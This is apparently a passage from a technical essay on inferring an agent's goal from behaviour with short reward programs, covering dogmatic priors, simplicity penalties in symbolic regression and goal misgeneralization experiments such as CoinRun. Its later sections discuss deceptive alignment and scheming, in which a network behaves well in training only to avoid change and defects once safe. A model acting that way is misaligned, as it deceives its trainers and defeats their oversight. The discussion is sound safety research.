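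Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior over all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy π, however foolish, they construct a universal prior that puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, and gives zero reward forever once it deviates. They call this a dogmatic prior. While the agent follows π, this environment and the normal ones predict the same observations, so the agent's experience never weakens its belief that deviating will end all reward. It departs from π only if it expects almost no reward from following it.

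Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent is to obey the policy π whenever it expects π to earn more than 0.01. The agent then continues to assign about 99 per cent probability to the threatening environment, so disobeying has an expected value below 0.01. Yet a program for the ordinary machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction is longer because it must include a description of π, but a simple π adds little. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward for each digit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets one digit in three right, which is worse than guessing.

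A limit on translator length therefore offers little protection unless it is very tight. It also needs a reference machine to measure from, and Leike and Hutter observe that this only moves the arbitrary choice to that machine.

Their result shows what can happen on machines contrived for the purpose, which they themselves call unnatural. It doesn't show that ordinary programming languages behave this way. Solomonoff's guarantee for pure prediction also still holds, because a predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, whereas AIXI never sees the results of the actions it avoids. Inferring a goal from passive recordings is more like AIXI's situation. The observer in the corridor never sees what the agent would do with the coin elsewhere, so 5 bits in the grammar can permanently determine which goal the observer infers.

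*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration to AIXI can alleviate the problem, much as moving the coin would for the observer. But Leike and Hutter describe one exploring agent that has to take actions it already expects to be very harmful or dangerous. Testing whether a robot avoids lava may carry a similar risk, unlike moving a coin.

### Is the appeal to simplicity circular?

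The deeper objection is that simplicity may not be what makes a predictor reliable. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) examines a popular argument that preferring simple hypotheses leads to the truth because Solomonoff's predictors favour short descriptions and are also reliable.

Sterkenburg's reply rests on a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter that two sets of predictors are identical. The first set contains the predictors one gets from Solomonoff's definition by varying the universal machine. The second contains those one gets by averaging over every source whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, using any prior that a computer can approximate in the same way. Choosing a machine therefore amounts to choosing a prior, and all the predictors share the assumption that a source of this computable kind produced the data.

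Solomonoff's guarantee also holds for any method that averages over a list of sources containing the true one, whether or not the prior favours anything that looks simple. As Sterkenburg puts it, "We got out what we put in, after all": the argument shows that predictors that assume a computable source do well when the source is computable.

Sterkenburg later extends the point to computable methods. Every computable predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so prefers simple hypotheses in some code. Advice to prefer simplicity is therefore empty until someone specifies the code. The choice of machine can still matter in the long run, because the guarantee of convergence holds for the ideal predictors, which nobody can compute, and two computable approximations of them need not converge. Sterkenburg credits this dilemma to the philosopher Sven Neth.

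The problem arose before computers were involved, when the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the 1950s for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. In English, "grue" needs a longer definition than "green". But for someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date and green otherwise), "green" needs the longer definition, because it means grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Sterkenburg concludes that one can extend a pattern into the future only after deciding which patterns are worth extending, and that a Bayesian prior has the advantage of making that decision visible to others.

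The 2016 paper criticizes only Solomonoff's theory. It says this criticism has no direct bearing on the minimum description length principle, which was inspired by that theory but works differently. Reward searches mostly use minimum description length, but the Occam bound cannot justify choosing one grammar over another either, because it holds for any code fixed in advance.

Solomonoff spent years looking for a machine free of arbitrary choices. According to Sterkenburg, he later gave up and came to see the choice of machine as a necessary way of supplying prior information. It makes sense to treat the choice of grammar for reward programs the same way. If an engineer includes "on coin" in the grammar because earlier agents in similar buildings went after coins, others can check that reason against those agents' behaviour. Saying only that the coin has the shorter program gives them no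 such reason to check, because the program's length depends on the grammar the engineer chose.

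## Whether the length penalty or the search decides the answer

Most useful grammars contain far too many programs to score them all. A length penalty can rank only the programs that the search tries, so the answer depends on the search as well as the penalty. For instance, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran three searches with the same score, and going through automata from smallest to largest found worse candidates than a search guided by the surprise calculation.

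When a search returns the wrong program and researchers know the true goal, they can find the cause by scoring the true program in the same way as the returned one. If the true program scores better, the search missed it. If it scores worse, the fault lies with the score or the demonstrations, and a better search wouldn't have helped. After one demonstration of the key and the switch, "key, then switch" scores 8 bits and "switch on" scores 7, where lower is better, so even a perfect search would return "switch on" for an agent that wants the key first. After two demonstrations the scores are 8 and 11, so only a poor search would return "switch on".

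### What each search tries first

The simplest search draws programs at random from the grammar and keeps the best one. A program of L bits comes up about once in 2^L draws, so this search favours short programs even if the score ignores length. In the grid world, "key, then switch" takes 8 bits and has a 32 per cent chance of appearing in 100 draws. The other 68 per cent of the time, an observer with two demonstrations gets a program that ignores the order of events, just as if the penalty had been too heavy. Raising the chance to 95 per cent takes 766 draws. Unlike a length penalty, this bias fades as the number of draws grows.

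A search can instead list every program up to some size. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, do this for symbolic regression, the problem of finding a formula that fits a set of measurements. They write each formula as a tree whose nodes are operators, variables and adjustable constants. A straight line, for example, has five nodes. With eight basic symbols and at most ten nodes, there are 5.2 million valid trees but only 134,234 different formulas, an average of about 39 trees per formula. The search covers every formula within the limit but cannot return one that needs more nodes. According to Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, a run to ten nodes takes about 200 hours of processor time, and even far more processor time would raise the limit by only about one node.

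Genetic searches keep a population of programs, discard those that fit badly, and make new ones from the survivors. Mutation replaces a random part of a program with a newly grown one, and crossover swaps parts between two programs. Such a search tends to produce programs similar to those that already fit, and these are not always short. Suppose mutation picks one of the three nodes of then(key held, switch on) and grows a replacement from the grid-world grammar. The result is shorter with probability 4/24, equally long with probability 9/24 and longer with probability 11/24. A program that is a single atom can't get shorter. A genetic search that starts from short programs therefore drifts towards longer ones unless a penalty or a size limit prevents this.

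A person can also write most of the program and leave the search only a few gaps to fill. Every candidate then has the same structure, so a penalty on structure can't distinguish between them. Language models favor familiar code, which is how GRACE works without a length penalty. Some methods rule out unlikely candidates entirely. Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-based Planning for Symbolic Regression*, build formulas one symbol at a time and by default consider only the three symbols that a pretrained network ranks as most likely, so the search never reaches a formula that needs a lower-ranked symbol at any step.

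Desmond describes a test in which the search decided the answer. Six programs received 100,000 noiseless points from an unknown curve in one variable. One of them, an exhaustive search, found a seven-node formula, 0.3989 × 0.6065^(x²), whose constants identify it as the standard bell curve. Four of the other five never found the bell curve, so no penalty weight could have made them return it. The fifth, a genetic program called Operon, found an eleven-node form of it. Desmond helped develop the exhaustive method, and the test suits it because the formula is short and has only one variable. Exhaustive search would not work for recovering a 200-line program.

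### Penalties from symbolic regression

Reward searches face the same trade-off between size and fit as symbolic regression, and can borrow its penalties. The simplest measure of size is the number of nodes. Many symbolic regression tools plot each formula's error against its node count and report the Pareto front, which consists of the formulas that no other formula beats on one measure without being worse on the other. Choosing among these formulas requires another criterion. PySR, a popular tool, offers a score that measures how steeply the logarithm of the error falls as nodes are added. Bartlett and colleagues see little justification for that rule in information theory.

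Other methods combine size and error in one number. Xu, Liu and Sun (2023), in *RSRM*, score a formula with l nodes as

η^l / (1 + E),

where E is the square root of the summed squared errors and η is a discount slightly below 1. Each node multiplies the score by η, so an extra node is worth having only if it shrinks 1 + E by a larger factor. With η = 0.99, once E is below about 0.01 no further node can pay for itself. If the measurements are in metres, switching to millimetres makes E a thousand times larger, and the same node may then be worth adding.

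Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, infer short programs that turn one image into another. They multiply the error by a factor λ greater than 1 for every step in the program and choose the number of steps with the lowest product. With λ = 1.1, an extra step lowers the product only if it cuts the error by more than 9 per cent. But a program with no error has a product of zero however many steps it takes, so this penalty can't penalise a program that fits perfectly by memorising its data.

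A more serious problem arises when a score uses the average error instead of the total. In the key and switch example, the longer goal scores better after two demonstrations because surprise adds up. If the observer averaged the surprise instead, the totals would be 7 for "switch on" and 8 for "key, then switch", whether there were one demonstration or a thousand. The observer would always infer "switch on", because more demonstrations would not give the evidence more weight against the fixed penalty. An engineer who averages must therefore reduce the penalty weight as the recordings accumulate.

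The full MDL score avoids this by measuring everything in bits or nats and adding it up. Desmond assigns k·ln(n) nats to the structure of a formula with k nodes and n distinct symbols. In a language with a tangent operator, tan(x) has two nodes and two symbols and takes 1.4 nats. Without that operator, the same function is sin(x)/cos(x), which has five nodes and four symbols and takes 6.9 nats. This slightly undercounts, since a reader would also need to know which n symbols are in use. Each whole number in the formula adds its own logarithm, and adjustable constants add a separate term.

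### What a constant costs

Node counts penalize every constant equally, whether it is 7 or 7.31648. An earlier program, AI Feynman, calculates the penalty for constants using a precision that the user sets arbitrarily. Bartlett and colleagues make the penalty depend on the data, so that it is larger for a constant that has to be precise for the formula to fit well.

Suppose an agent walks along a 16-metre corridor and stops near the same place each time, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. One program is "stop at 7.3 metres". Another is "stop halfway between the door and the window", which is what the agent is trying to do. The first has two nodes and two symbols, which take 2 bits by Desmond's formula, before counting the constant. The second has four nodes and four symbols, which take 8 bits, and it has no constant.

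Writing a position to the nearest δ metres takes log₂(16/δ) bits. Coarser rounding makes the constant shorter but the fit worse. The rounding error has an average square of δ²/12, so over n recordings with scatter σ it adds nδ²/(24σ²) nats of surprise on average. The sum of the two costs is lowest when

δ = σ·√(12/n).

Four times as many recordings therefore halve the best spacing and make the constant one bit longer.

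| Recordings | Best spacing | Bits for the constant | "Stop at 7.3 metres" | "Stop halfway" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 cm | 4.5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 35 cm | 5.5 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 16 | 17 cm | 6.5 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 64 | 9 cm | 7.5 | 9.5 | 8 |

The last two columns leave out the surprise, which is the same for both programs on average. Fitting the constant to the accidental scatter lowers the surprise by half a nat, and rounding the constant raises it by the same amount. From about eight recordings on, the shorter formula, which contains the constant, has a greater description length than the longer one. Penalizing node count instead would select the formula with the constant for any number of recordings, and that formula would predict the wrong stopping place if the window moved.

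This penalty doesn't rule out constants. If the agent were aiming 40 centimetres to one side of the midpoint, the "halfway" program would add 2.9 bits of surprise per recording, and the program with the constant would score better from the start.

A complete search with a full MDL score may still not rank the accepted answer first. Bartlett and colleagues ran such a search on measurements of how fast the universe has expanded. About 40 formulas gave a shorter description of the data than the Friedmann equation, the standard account. Unless that equation is wrong, the measurements were too few or too noisy to identify it, and a better search couldn't have helped.

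### Changing the penalty weight

Shojaee and colleagues tested several penalty weights in symbolic regression. Their method tries out possible next symbols, lets the pretrained network complete each formula, and scores the results by

1/(1 + error) + λ·exp(−l/L),

where l is the length of the formula, L the greatest length the network allows, and λ the penalty weight. The table compares this guided search with simply sampling formulas from the same network. A solution counts as accurate if it explains more than 99 per cent of the variation in the test data. There were 119 physics equations and 14 problems about systems that change over time.

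| Search | Physics: accurate | Physics: average nodes | Change over time: accurate | Change over time: average nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 85% | 51 | 5 of 14 | 50 |
| Guided, λ = 0 | 95% | 84 | 13 of 14 | 83 |
| Guided, λ = 0.1 | 95% | 57 | 11 of 14 | 56 |
| Guided, λ = 0.5 | 92% | 50 | 10 of 14 | 47 |
| Guided, λ = 1 | 92% | 47 | 8 of 14 | 43 |

Both the search method and the weight on the length penalty affected the results. At about 50 nodes, the guided search solved twice as many of the 14 problems as sampling did. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 made the guided search fail on five of the 13 problems it could solve. On the physics equations, the first small penalty removed a third of the nodes with almost no loss of accuracy. The guided search kept its advantage there when both methods generated the same number of formulas.

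The penalty helped most outside the range of the training data. On a separate set of artificial problems, the search with no penalty fitted the training points best but did poorly on inputs spread more than eight times as widely. An observer who wants to predict an agent's behavior in a new building must also extrapolate, so this is the best evidence here that a penalty could help. The evidence is indirect because these formulas were fitted to known numbers, whereas nobody sees an agent's rewards.

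### Symbolic rewards with a limit on depth

An early search for short reward formulas had no length penalty. In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020) bred a population of reward trees by mutation and crossover. Each tree gave a reward at every step, and a neural network learned to maximise that reward. Trees survived if their networks earned the highest scores in the game itself. The method used no demonstrations, so it searched for rewards that are useful for training rather than trying to infer the goal behind recorded behaviour.

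A limit of three layers kept the trees small. A layer can evidently hold several operations, since the one tree the paper prints is nested ten deep. In the full method, half of a population of 50 learned from these symbolic rewards, and the other half evolved their networks directly from the game score. The combination clearly beat evolution alone on three of four simulated bodies. The symbolic rewards alone did badly on those bodies, but were enough to reach the top score in two simple games, PixelCopter and Catcher.

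The printed tree comes from PixelCopter, a game in which a helicopter has to avoid obstacles. Nearly all of its 22 operations have no effect on the reward, although Sheikh and colleagues say it appears to rely on trigonometric functions of positions. The last step returns whichever is smaller, one tenth of the action's code or the result of an equality test. The test compares a number that is never positive with one that is never negative, so it succeeds only if both are zero, which requires an action code of 0. The reward is then zero, and if the test fails, it is also zero unless the action's code is negative. If the game numbers its actions 0 and 1, the program gives every action a reward of zero and can't guide learning.

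That tree may not be the one behind the best player, but it shows that a depth limit doesn't favor the shorter of two equivalent programs. The tree received the same score as a one-symbol program with the same output, whereas even a tiny length penalty would have ranked the shorter program higher.

### Structure by hand, numbers by inference

In Zhou and Li's method, an engineer writes a reward program with gaps, and the method uses demonstrations only to fill them. The programs for the three maze tasks have 5, 8 and 12 gaps. The engineer also writes constraints that rule out loopholes, such as earning reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. The prior gives equal probability to all gap values that satisfy the constraints.

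The search keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the values and adjusts it until an adversarial neural network has trouble distinguishing the demonstrations from behaviour that the program would reward. The objective also contains an entropy term, which favours a wide distribution. Halving the width for one gap lowers the entropy by ln 2 nats, or one bit, which is also the length added by writing a constant to one more binary digit. So the method discourages finely tuned constants, even though it has no penalty on program length.

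With ten demonstrations per task, agents trained faster on the learned rewards than on the default reward, which arrives only at the end of the maze. The learned rewards also worked in larger mazes of the same kind. One demonstration worked as well as ten on the two easier tasks, and the hardest task needed about six. So few demonstrations could plausibly be enough because the engineer had already supplied most of the goal.

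The values still affected how fast agents learned. When Zhou and Li filled the gaps with random values that satisfied the constraints, agents in the simplest task learned faster than with the default reward, but more slowly than with the inferred values. In the task where the key is hidden in one of several rooms, agents learned more slowly with random values than with the default reward.

A later paper, *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022), separates the effect of structure from that of numbers. It replaces the program with a reward machine whose transitions can also depend on the history, such as how many doors the agent opened before finding the key. On the hidden-key task, the agent learned nothing in 5 million steps with a plain reward machine and hand-picked rewards. Adding the history conditions while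 keeping the same rewards let it learn. Changing two of the rewards by hand improved learning further, and inferring all eight from demonstrations worked best.

The longer machine was much better in this comparison, but a person had to come up with it. A search that only fills gaps can't add a missing condition, whatever length penalty it uses.

### A very weak prior on lines of code

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline with an explicit length penalty. In this benchmark, language models try to reconstruct 75 hidden game-playing programs from their play. The programs are policies, not reward programs, and come from five games, including poker. They are between 29 and 443 lines long. The score is the average distance between the reconstruction's actions and the hidden program's, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

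In the main method, a model revises one program over five rounds and may design opponents that provoke informative behaviour. The baseline sees one round of play, writes five programs independently, and keeps the one with the highest value of

−10·D − 0.01·c,

where D is the average distance on the observed play and c is the number of non-trivial lines divided by 100. A hundred extra lines therefore cost as much as 0.001 of distance. If one reads the score as a log-probability, a program that is 100 lines longer is 1 per cent less probable beforehand. In the grid world, one added condition makes a goal 32 times less probable. D is also an average, so more recordings would not change the exchange rate between lines and distance.

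With GPT-5, the average distance was 0.23 for the baseline, 0.15 for the main method and 0.16 for the main method without designed opponents. With GPT-5.4-mini, the averages were 0.28, 0.23 and 0.23 in the same order, though the baseline did best on one of the five games. Two other models failed to produce valid code within the baseline's single round. Picking the best of five existing programs at random gave 0.35.

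These results provide almost no evidence about the effect of the length penalty. The baseline had fewer recordings and no chance to revise, and the penalty could change which program was chosen only when two candidates fitted almost equally well. If their lengths differed by 200 lines, their distances would have to differ by less than 0.002. The instructions probably had more influence on length, since the model was told to try a different approach each time, and one of those approaches was to look for minimal if-then rules.

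Changing the search had a large effect. When Rahmani and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 different software for editing and testing its code, the distance fell from 0.15 to 0.12. Letting the model reason for longer brought it down to 0.08. At the baseline's trade-off between distance and code length, the total improvement of 0.07 is equivalent to 7,000 lines of code.

### The missing experiment

Few studies of reward and goal inference seem to test different penalty weights. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used one penalty weight, Sheikh and colleagues kept the same depth limit throughout, and Rahmani and colleagues used a single setting.

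The closest experiment searched for strategies for a known reward. In *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, Correa, Griffiths and Daw (2024) searched for programs that choose between two slot machines with unknown odds, and tried six weights on performance relative to simplicity. The best programs ranged from "repeat a choice that won and switch after a loss" to longer ones that keep a running tally of wins and losses. In their grammar, each step up in a whole number adds one bit to a program's length, so the large constant that makes choices nearly deterministic carries a larger penalty. This penalty helped to reproduce the human habit of choosing more randomly at the start of a longer game. The experiment shows that a length penalty can shape behaviour in detail, but not whether it helps an observer to find somebody else's goal.

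An experiment on goals would need a grammar small enough to list every program up to a certain length. The researchers would simulate agents with known goals, some short and some with conditions that rarely apply. They would give the same demonstrations to an exhaustive search, a genetic search and a language model, and the last two would score the same number of candidates. They would run each search with several penalty weights, including zero, and with one to a hundred demonstrations. The exhaustive search would show which program scores best under each weight, so the researchers could count how often the other two miss it. They would then test whether the chosen programs still predict the agents' behaviour in new environments.

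Part of this would take little work, because Rahmani and colleagues' baseline generates its five candidate programs before it applies the penalty. Anyone with the saved programs could rescore them with a penalty weight of 0, 1 or 100 instead of 0.01.

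## Whether short reward programs reveal what a trained network wants

A trained neural network's goal, if it has one, is a product of training, and the rewards given in training can fit more than one goal, just as the behavior an observer sees can. If a coin is always at the right-hand end of a corridor and a network is rewarded for reaching it, the network scores equally well whether it pursues the coin or the right-hand end. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if the training environment is ambiguous between goals, a network can do well in training and then competently pursue the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof doesn't identify which goal the network will learn.

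### Two claims about simplicity

The first claim is that observers should prefer a short reward program among those that fit the behaviour. The second is a hypothesis that gradient descent, the standard method of training a network by adjusting its weights in small steps, tends to produce networks with simple goals. The advice to observers can be sound even if the hypothesis is false, because the Occam bound holds however the agent acquired its goal. Even if the hypothesis is true, it may not help the observer, because goals that are simple for gradient descent may require long programs in the observer's grammar.

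A program-length prior is a good guide to learned goals only if the two kinds of simplicity match. Suppose researchers train the same kind of network many times, and a share P(g) of the runs produces a network that pursues goal g. Write T(g) = −log₂ P(g), and let L(g) be the goal's length in the grammar. For any two goals g and h that earn the same reward in training, the observer needs

L(g) − L(h) ≈ T(g) − T(h).

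This condition connects the two claims. If 99 training runs in 100 lead to the edge and one leads to the coin, training's bias toward the edge is equivalent to a 6.6-bit difference in description length. The original grid-world grammar gives both goals 3 bits, so an observer using it would assign them even odds. If the observer used a grammar in which the edge took 5 bits more than the coin, they would be 97 per cent confident in the coin, even though 99 networks in 100 would be pursuing the edge.

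A reward program that predicts a network's behaviour may not describe anything inside the network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the behavioural objective, which perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, from the mesa-objective, which a network uses if its own computation searches for actions that score well. A bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, but it has no mesa-objective because it doesn't search for anything.

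### Why a wrong goal might be shorter

Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect trained networks to search. A route through a maze with 500 left-or-right turns takes 500 bits to write down and is useless in any other maze. A general procedure for finding paths can be much shorter. Training that favours short descriptions might therefore produce a network that searches, even if it is trained on only one maze.

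A network that works by searching needs a goal to search for. Training selects networks by their actions, so any goal that leads to good actions in training can result. If every door in the training mazes is red, "reach something red" works as well as "reach a door". Many goals work in training but few match the intended goal in every situation, so Hubinger and colleagues expect that some of the wrong goals will usually be shorter to describe than the intended one.

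They illustrate this with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced people who care about food and pain. Those goals can have short descriptions because people can sense both. A goal about genes would have needed a built-in model of DNA, since early humans could not have discovered DNA from what they saw.

"Short" here means short for a network with particular inputs, and a goal that is short for the network may not be short in an observer's grammar. Part of the argument holds in any reasonable language, because a long intended goal leaves room for many shorter ones. But the argument also requires that some of those shorter goals earn high reward in training, and there may be none if the language can express the intended goal briefly. A network that has already learned from a great deal of human writing may well have a short way to express "what the user asked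 for".

Trainers could try to rule out the shorter goals by choosing environments in which those goals lead to bad actions. Hubinger and colleagues point out that, if length determines how easily training finds a goal, the number of goals to rule out grows exponentially with the length of the intended one. For a 20-bit goal, there could be about a million. Trainers may need far fewer environments than that, because one environment can rule out many goals at once. If each ruled out half of the remaining goals, 20 would be enough. Any goals that survived would differ from the intended one only in situations the trainers didn't think to build.

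A limit on computing time could also favour wrong goals, though for a different reason than a bias towards simplicity. An animal needs less thought to pursue food directly than to work out, before each meal, how eating will affect the number of its descendants.

### Networks that only pretend

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger applied the simplicity argument to networks that behave well in training only to avoid being changed. The talk assumes that training has become so varied that a network can succeed only by understanding exactly what its trainers want. In effect, somebody has already moved the coin. Three kinds of network would then behave identically in training:

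- an internally aligned network, which has the trainers' goal built in;
- a corrigibly aligned network, whose goal is to find out what the trainers want and do it;
- a deceptive network, which has some other long-term goal and cooperates until it can safely stop.

Hubinger compares internally aligned, corrigible and deceptive networks by dividing each into a model of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. All three need the same model and procedure, so only their goals differ in length. The internally aligned network's goal must fully describe what the trainers want. The corrigible network needs a reliable rule for finding that out, which can be hard to specify. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees may end up following a person. The deceptive network can have any long-term goal, including the shortest. If the trainers' wishes become more complicated, the internally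 aligned network's goal gets longer relative to the deceptive network's.

In this argument, length is the amount of code needed to specify the network's algorithm in its weights, excluding whatever the network works out while running. A deceptive network can therefore have a short description and still reason at length about what its trainers want to see. Hubinger accepts that a bias towards fast networks would make deception less likely, but doubts that it would be practical. In the experiments the talk cites, the smallest networks that could fit their training data did worst on new data.

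The comparison between deceptive and corrigible networks seems the weakest part of the argument. A deceptive network must be able to work out what its trainers want, or it would fail in training. A corrigible network could use the same knowledge, with a goal that points to it, so both goals would be pointers into the same model of the world. If that model contains a million concepts, a code that treats them alike needs about 20 bits to point to either paperclips or the trainers' wishes. In a code with shorter pointers for common concepts, the two pointers might differ in length by ten bits or so.

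Whether a ten-bit difference matters depends on how strongly training penalises each bit, which nobody has measured for goals. Under a prior of 2^(−length), a ten-bit difference favours the shorter description by about a thousand to one, even though ten bits is less than the size of a single 16-bit weight and a network may have billions of weights. Hubinger also leaves the size of the gap open, and regards 10 bits as manageable and 10,000 as a far more serious problem.

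Changing the language alters description lengths by at most a constant, so if the trainers' wishes are complicated enough, the internally aligned goal will be longer than the deceptive one in any ordinary language. But the choice of language can change which of two pointers is shorter. "Paperclips" is a short word in English, but a network that helps people throughout its training may use the concept "what this person wants" constantly, and so have a shorter pointer to it than to paperclips.

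Hubinger also describes a scenario in which the course of training matters more than the length of the finished goal. In that case the result depends on which abilities the network acquires first and how much each step improves its performance.

### Counting possible goals

Simplicity arguments often appear alongside a cruder argument that counts possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form as expecting an X when there are many more Xs than Ys and no strong reason to expect a Y. In 2024 Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticised this reasoning as it appears in a report by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher. The report discusses networks that scheme, meaning they deceive their trainers to gain power later. According to this argument, a schemer could have almost any goal, while a network that isn't scheming must have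 a benign one, so there are more possible schemers.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would imply that networks can't generalise. Suppose a network has learned the answers to 10 of 20 yes-or-no questions. There are 1,024 ways to answer the other 10, and only one is completely right. Yet trained networks often do well on questions they haven't seen, because training does not pick among the possible answers at random.

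This reply is convincing against any count that treats all goals as equally likely, and some people who take scheming seriously accept it. It is less effective against the simplicity argument. Most of the 1,023 wrong sets of answers can't be produced by a short rule, but the right set often can. Weighting each set by 2^(−length), where length is that of its shortest rule, would therefore favour the right answers, as networks do. But the same weighting could also favour a short wrong goal over a long right one.

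Another response is that networks generalise partly because engineers found ways to prevent overfitting, and that it would have been reasonable to expect networks to overfit before then. On this view, the success of current methods gives little reassurance about scheming, since nobody has yet shown that a comparable method prevents it.

A simple count of goals depends on the language used to describe them. "Collect coins" may count as one goal, or as a thousand if the language distinguishes a thousand kinds of coin. Weighting goals by description length gives a definite answer, but only for a given grammar.

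One could avoid the grammar by generating networks with random weights, keeping those that do well in training, and counting how many pursue each goal. Hubinger's talk cites research by Mingard and colleagues suggesting that gradient descent finds solutions with roughly the frequencies this procedure would give. These frequencies depend on the network's architecture, which, unlike the grammar, is a property of the network. But for a large network and a hard task, almost no random setting of the weights would do well enough to keep.

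### The coin that moved

The best-known experiment on learned goals closely resembles the example of the coin at the edge. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network's only input was the pixels on the screen, and its only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The training levels varied in layout, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

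When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the network still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin, though it sometimes collected it on the way, as any player heading right would. In a similar experiment with 100,000 training levels, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the trained network got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. That small advantage may reflect the network's skill at staying alive, since the network didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right after passing it.

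Langosco and colleagues found that the network was much more likely to pursue the coin if just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level, and the network learned to find coins anywhere. Varying the goal's position helped less in a maze where the network had to reach cheese near the top right corner. It relied on the location until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large area.

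Training could have a very strong bias towards the edge and still produce the 2 per cent result. In a set of 100,000 levels, 2 per cent is 2,000 levels. If each of these provided one bit of evidence for the coin, together they would outweigh any difference in length below 2,000 bits.

"Reach the wall" and "move right" both explained the network's behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues ran a further experiment in which the wall was permeable. All 114 times the network reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the network's critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and these values showed no discernible difference when a coin was visible. The actor, which chooses the moves, behaved as if its goal were to move right, but the critic's estimates fitted the goal of reaching the wall, so no single reward program describes both.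 Langosco and colleagues also note that their experiments do not address whether the network searches internally for good actions.

The original grid-world grammar would not have predicted the outcome, because its programs for the coin and the edge are equally long. The grammar with colours and shapes would have favoured the edge, and it may seem a better match for a network that sees only pixels. Neither grammar can express "move right", which concerns actions rather than places. A grammar with an atom for each button on the controller would make "move right" one of the shortest goals. It is easy to choose a grammar that fits the result after seeing it, so CoinRun alone can't confirm any of them.

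### One grammar for several tasks

A grammar chosen to fit CoinRun should also predict what networks learn in other tasks. The first three tasks in the table come from Langosco and colleagues, and the last is from Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

| What earned reward in training | Competing goals | What the network later pursued |
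|---|---|---|
| Cheese, always in the top right corner | Cheese or corner | The corner |
| A yellow diagonal line | Yellow things or lines | A yellow gem over a red line, 89% of the time |
| Opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Chests or keys | Keys, even when it had more than it needed |
| An object with a fixed colour and shape | Colour or shape | More often the shape |

A grammar with one equally likely atom for each of these features would predict a tie in every row, yet the networks showed a preference each time. No fixed ranking of colour and shape fits all the results either. Making colour shorter than shape would fit the yellow line result and an experiment described in Hubinger's talk, in which a network that learned to classify coloured shapes always went by colour, but it would not fit Brown and Young's result. Making shape shorter would do the reverse.

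In the task with keys and chests, the network's preference for keys may have little to do with length, since "collect keys" and "open chests" are about equally long. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to collect keys because pursuing that goal led to reward more often during training. That frequency affects how easily a network learns a goal, but it doesn't appear in the goal's program.

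Learned goals also depend on which levels the trainers choose. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training methods on a version of keys and chests and two tasks involving cheese, varying how often networks see levels that separate the true goal from a proxy. When these levels were rare or absent, networks could learn the proxy and pursue it competently. Changing the share of these levels did not change the length of either goal, so length alone could not have predicted when a network would learn the true goal.

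### Measuring what networks find easy

Brown and Young studied the competition between colour and shape in 298 networks. They trained each network to reach one object, or two in order, in small mazes. They then tested it 100 times on every pair from a set of 24 objects, including objects with a colour or shape it had never seen. The networks' choices were fairly consistent, although training had not determined them. For the 108 networks trained without distracting objects, Brown and Young used the noisy-rational formula to fit a single score to each object. In 90 per cent of the pairs held out from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object a network would reach more often. A table of 24 numbers is a simple reward program, so reward programs can summarise the behaviour of at least some networks.

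Predicting those numbers is harder. Every training goal consisted of one colour and one shape, so a grammar whose atoms are equally long gives every goal the same description length. Yet crosses influenced what the networks learned more than any other feature, and black had the least influence. Networks also continued to value features of the first object after training on the second, even if the second object didn't share them.

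Brown and Young's model predicts the scores from a network's training history. In its simplest form, each feature has a salience and a weight. An object's score is the sum of salience times weight over its features. Training on an object raises the weights of its features in proportion to their salience, until the object's score reaches a target.

Suppose shapes have a salience of 2, colours have a salience of 1, and the target is 5. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a weight of 2 and "red" a weight of 1, so they contribute 4 and 1 to the score. Given a choice between a blue cross and a red ring, the network reaches the cross about 20 times as often. The trainers then switch to red rings. A red ring already scores 1, so training only has to add 4. This raises the contribution of "red" to 1.8, and "ring" contributes 3.2, less than the 4 it would contribute in a new network. A red cross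 now scores 5.8, so the network chooses it more often than the red ring it has just been trained to reach, which scores 5.

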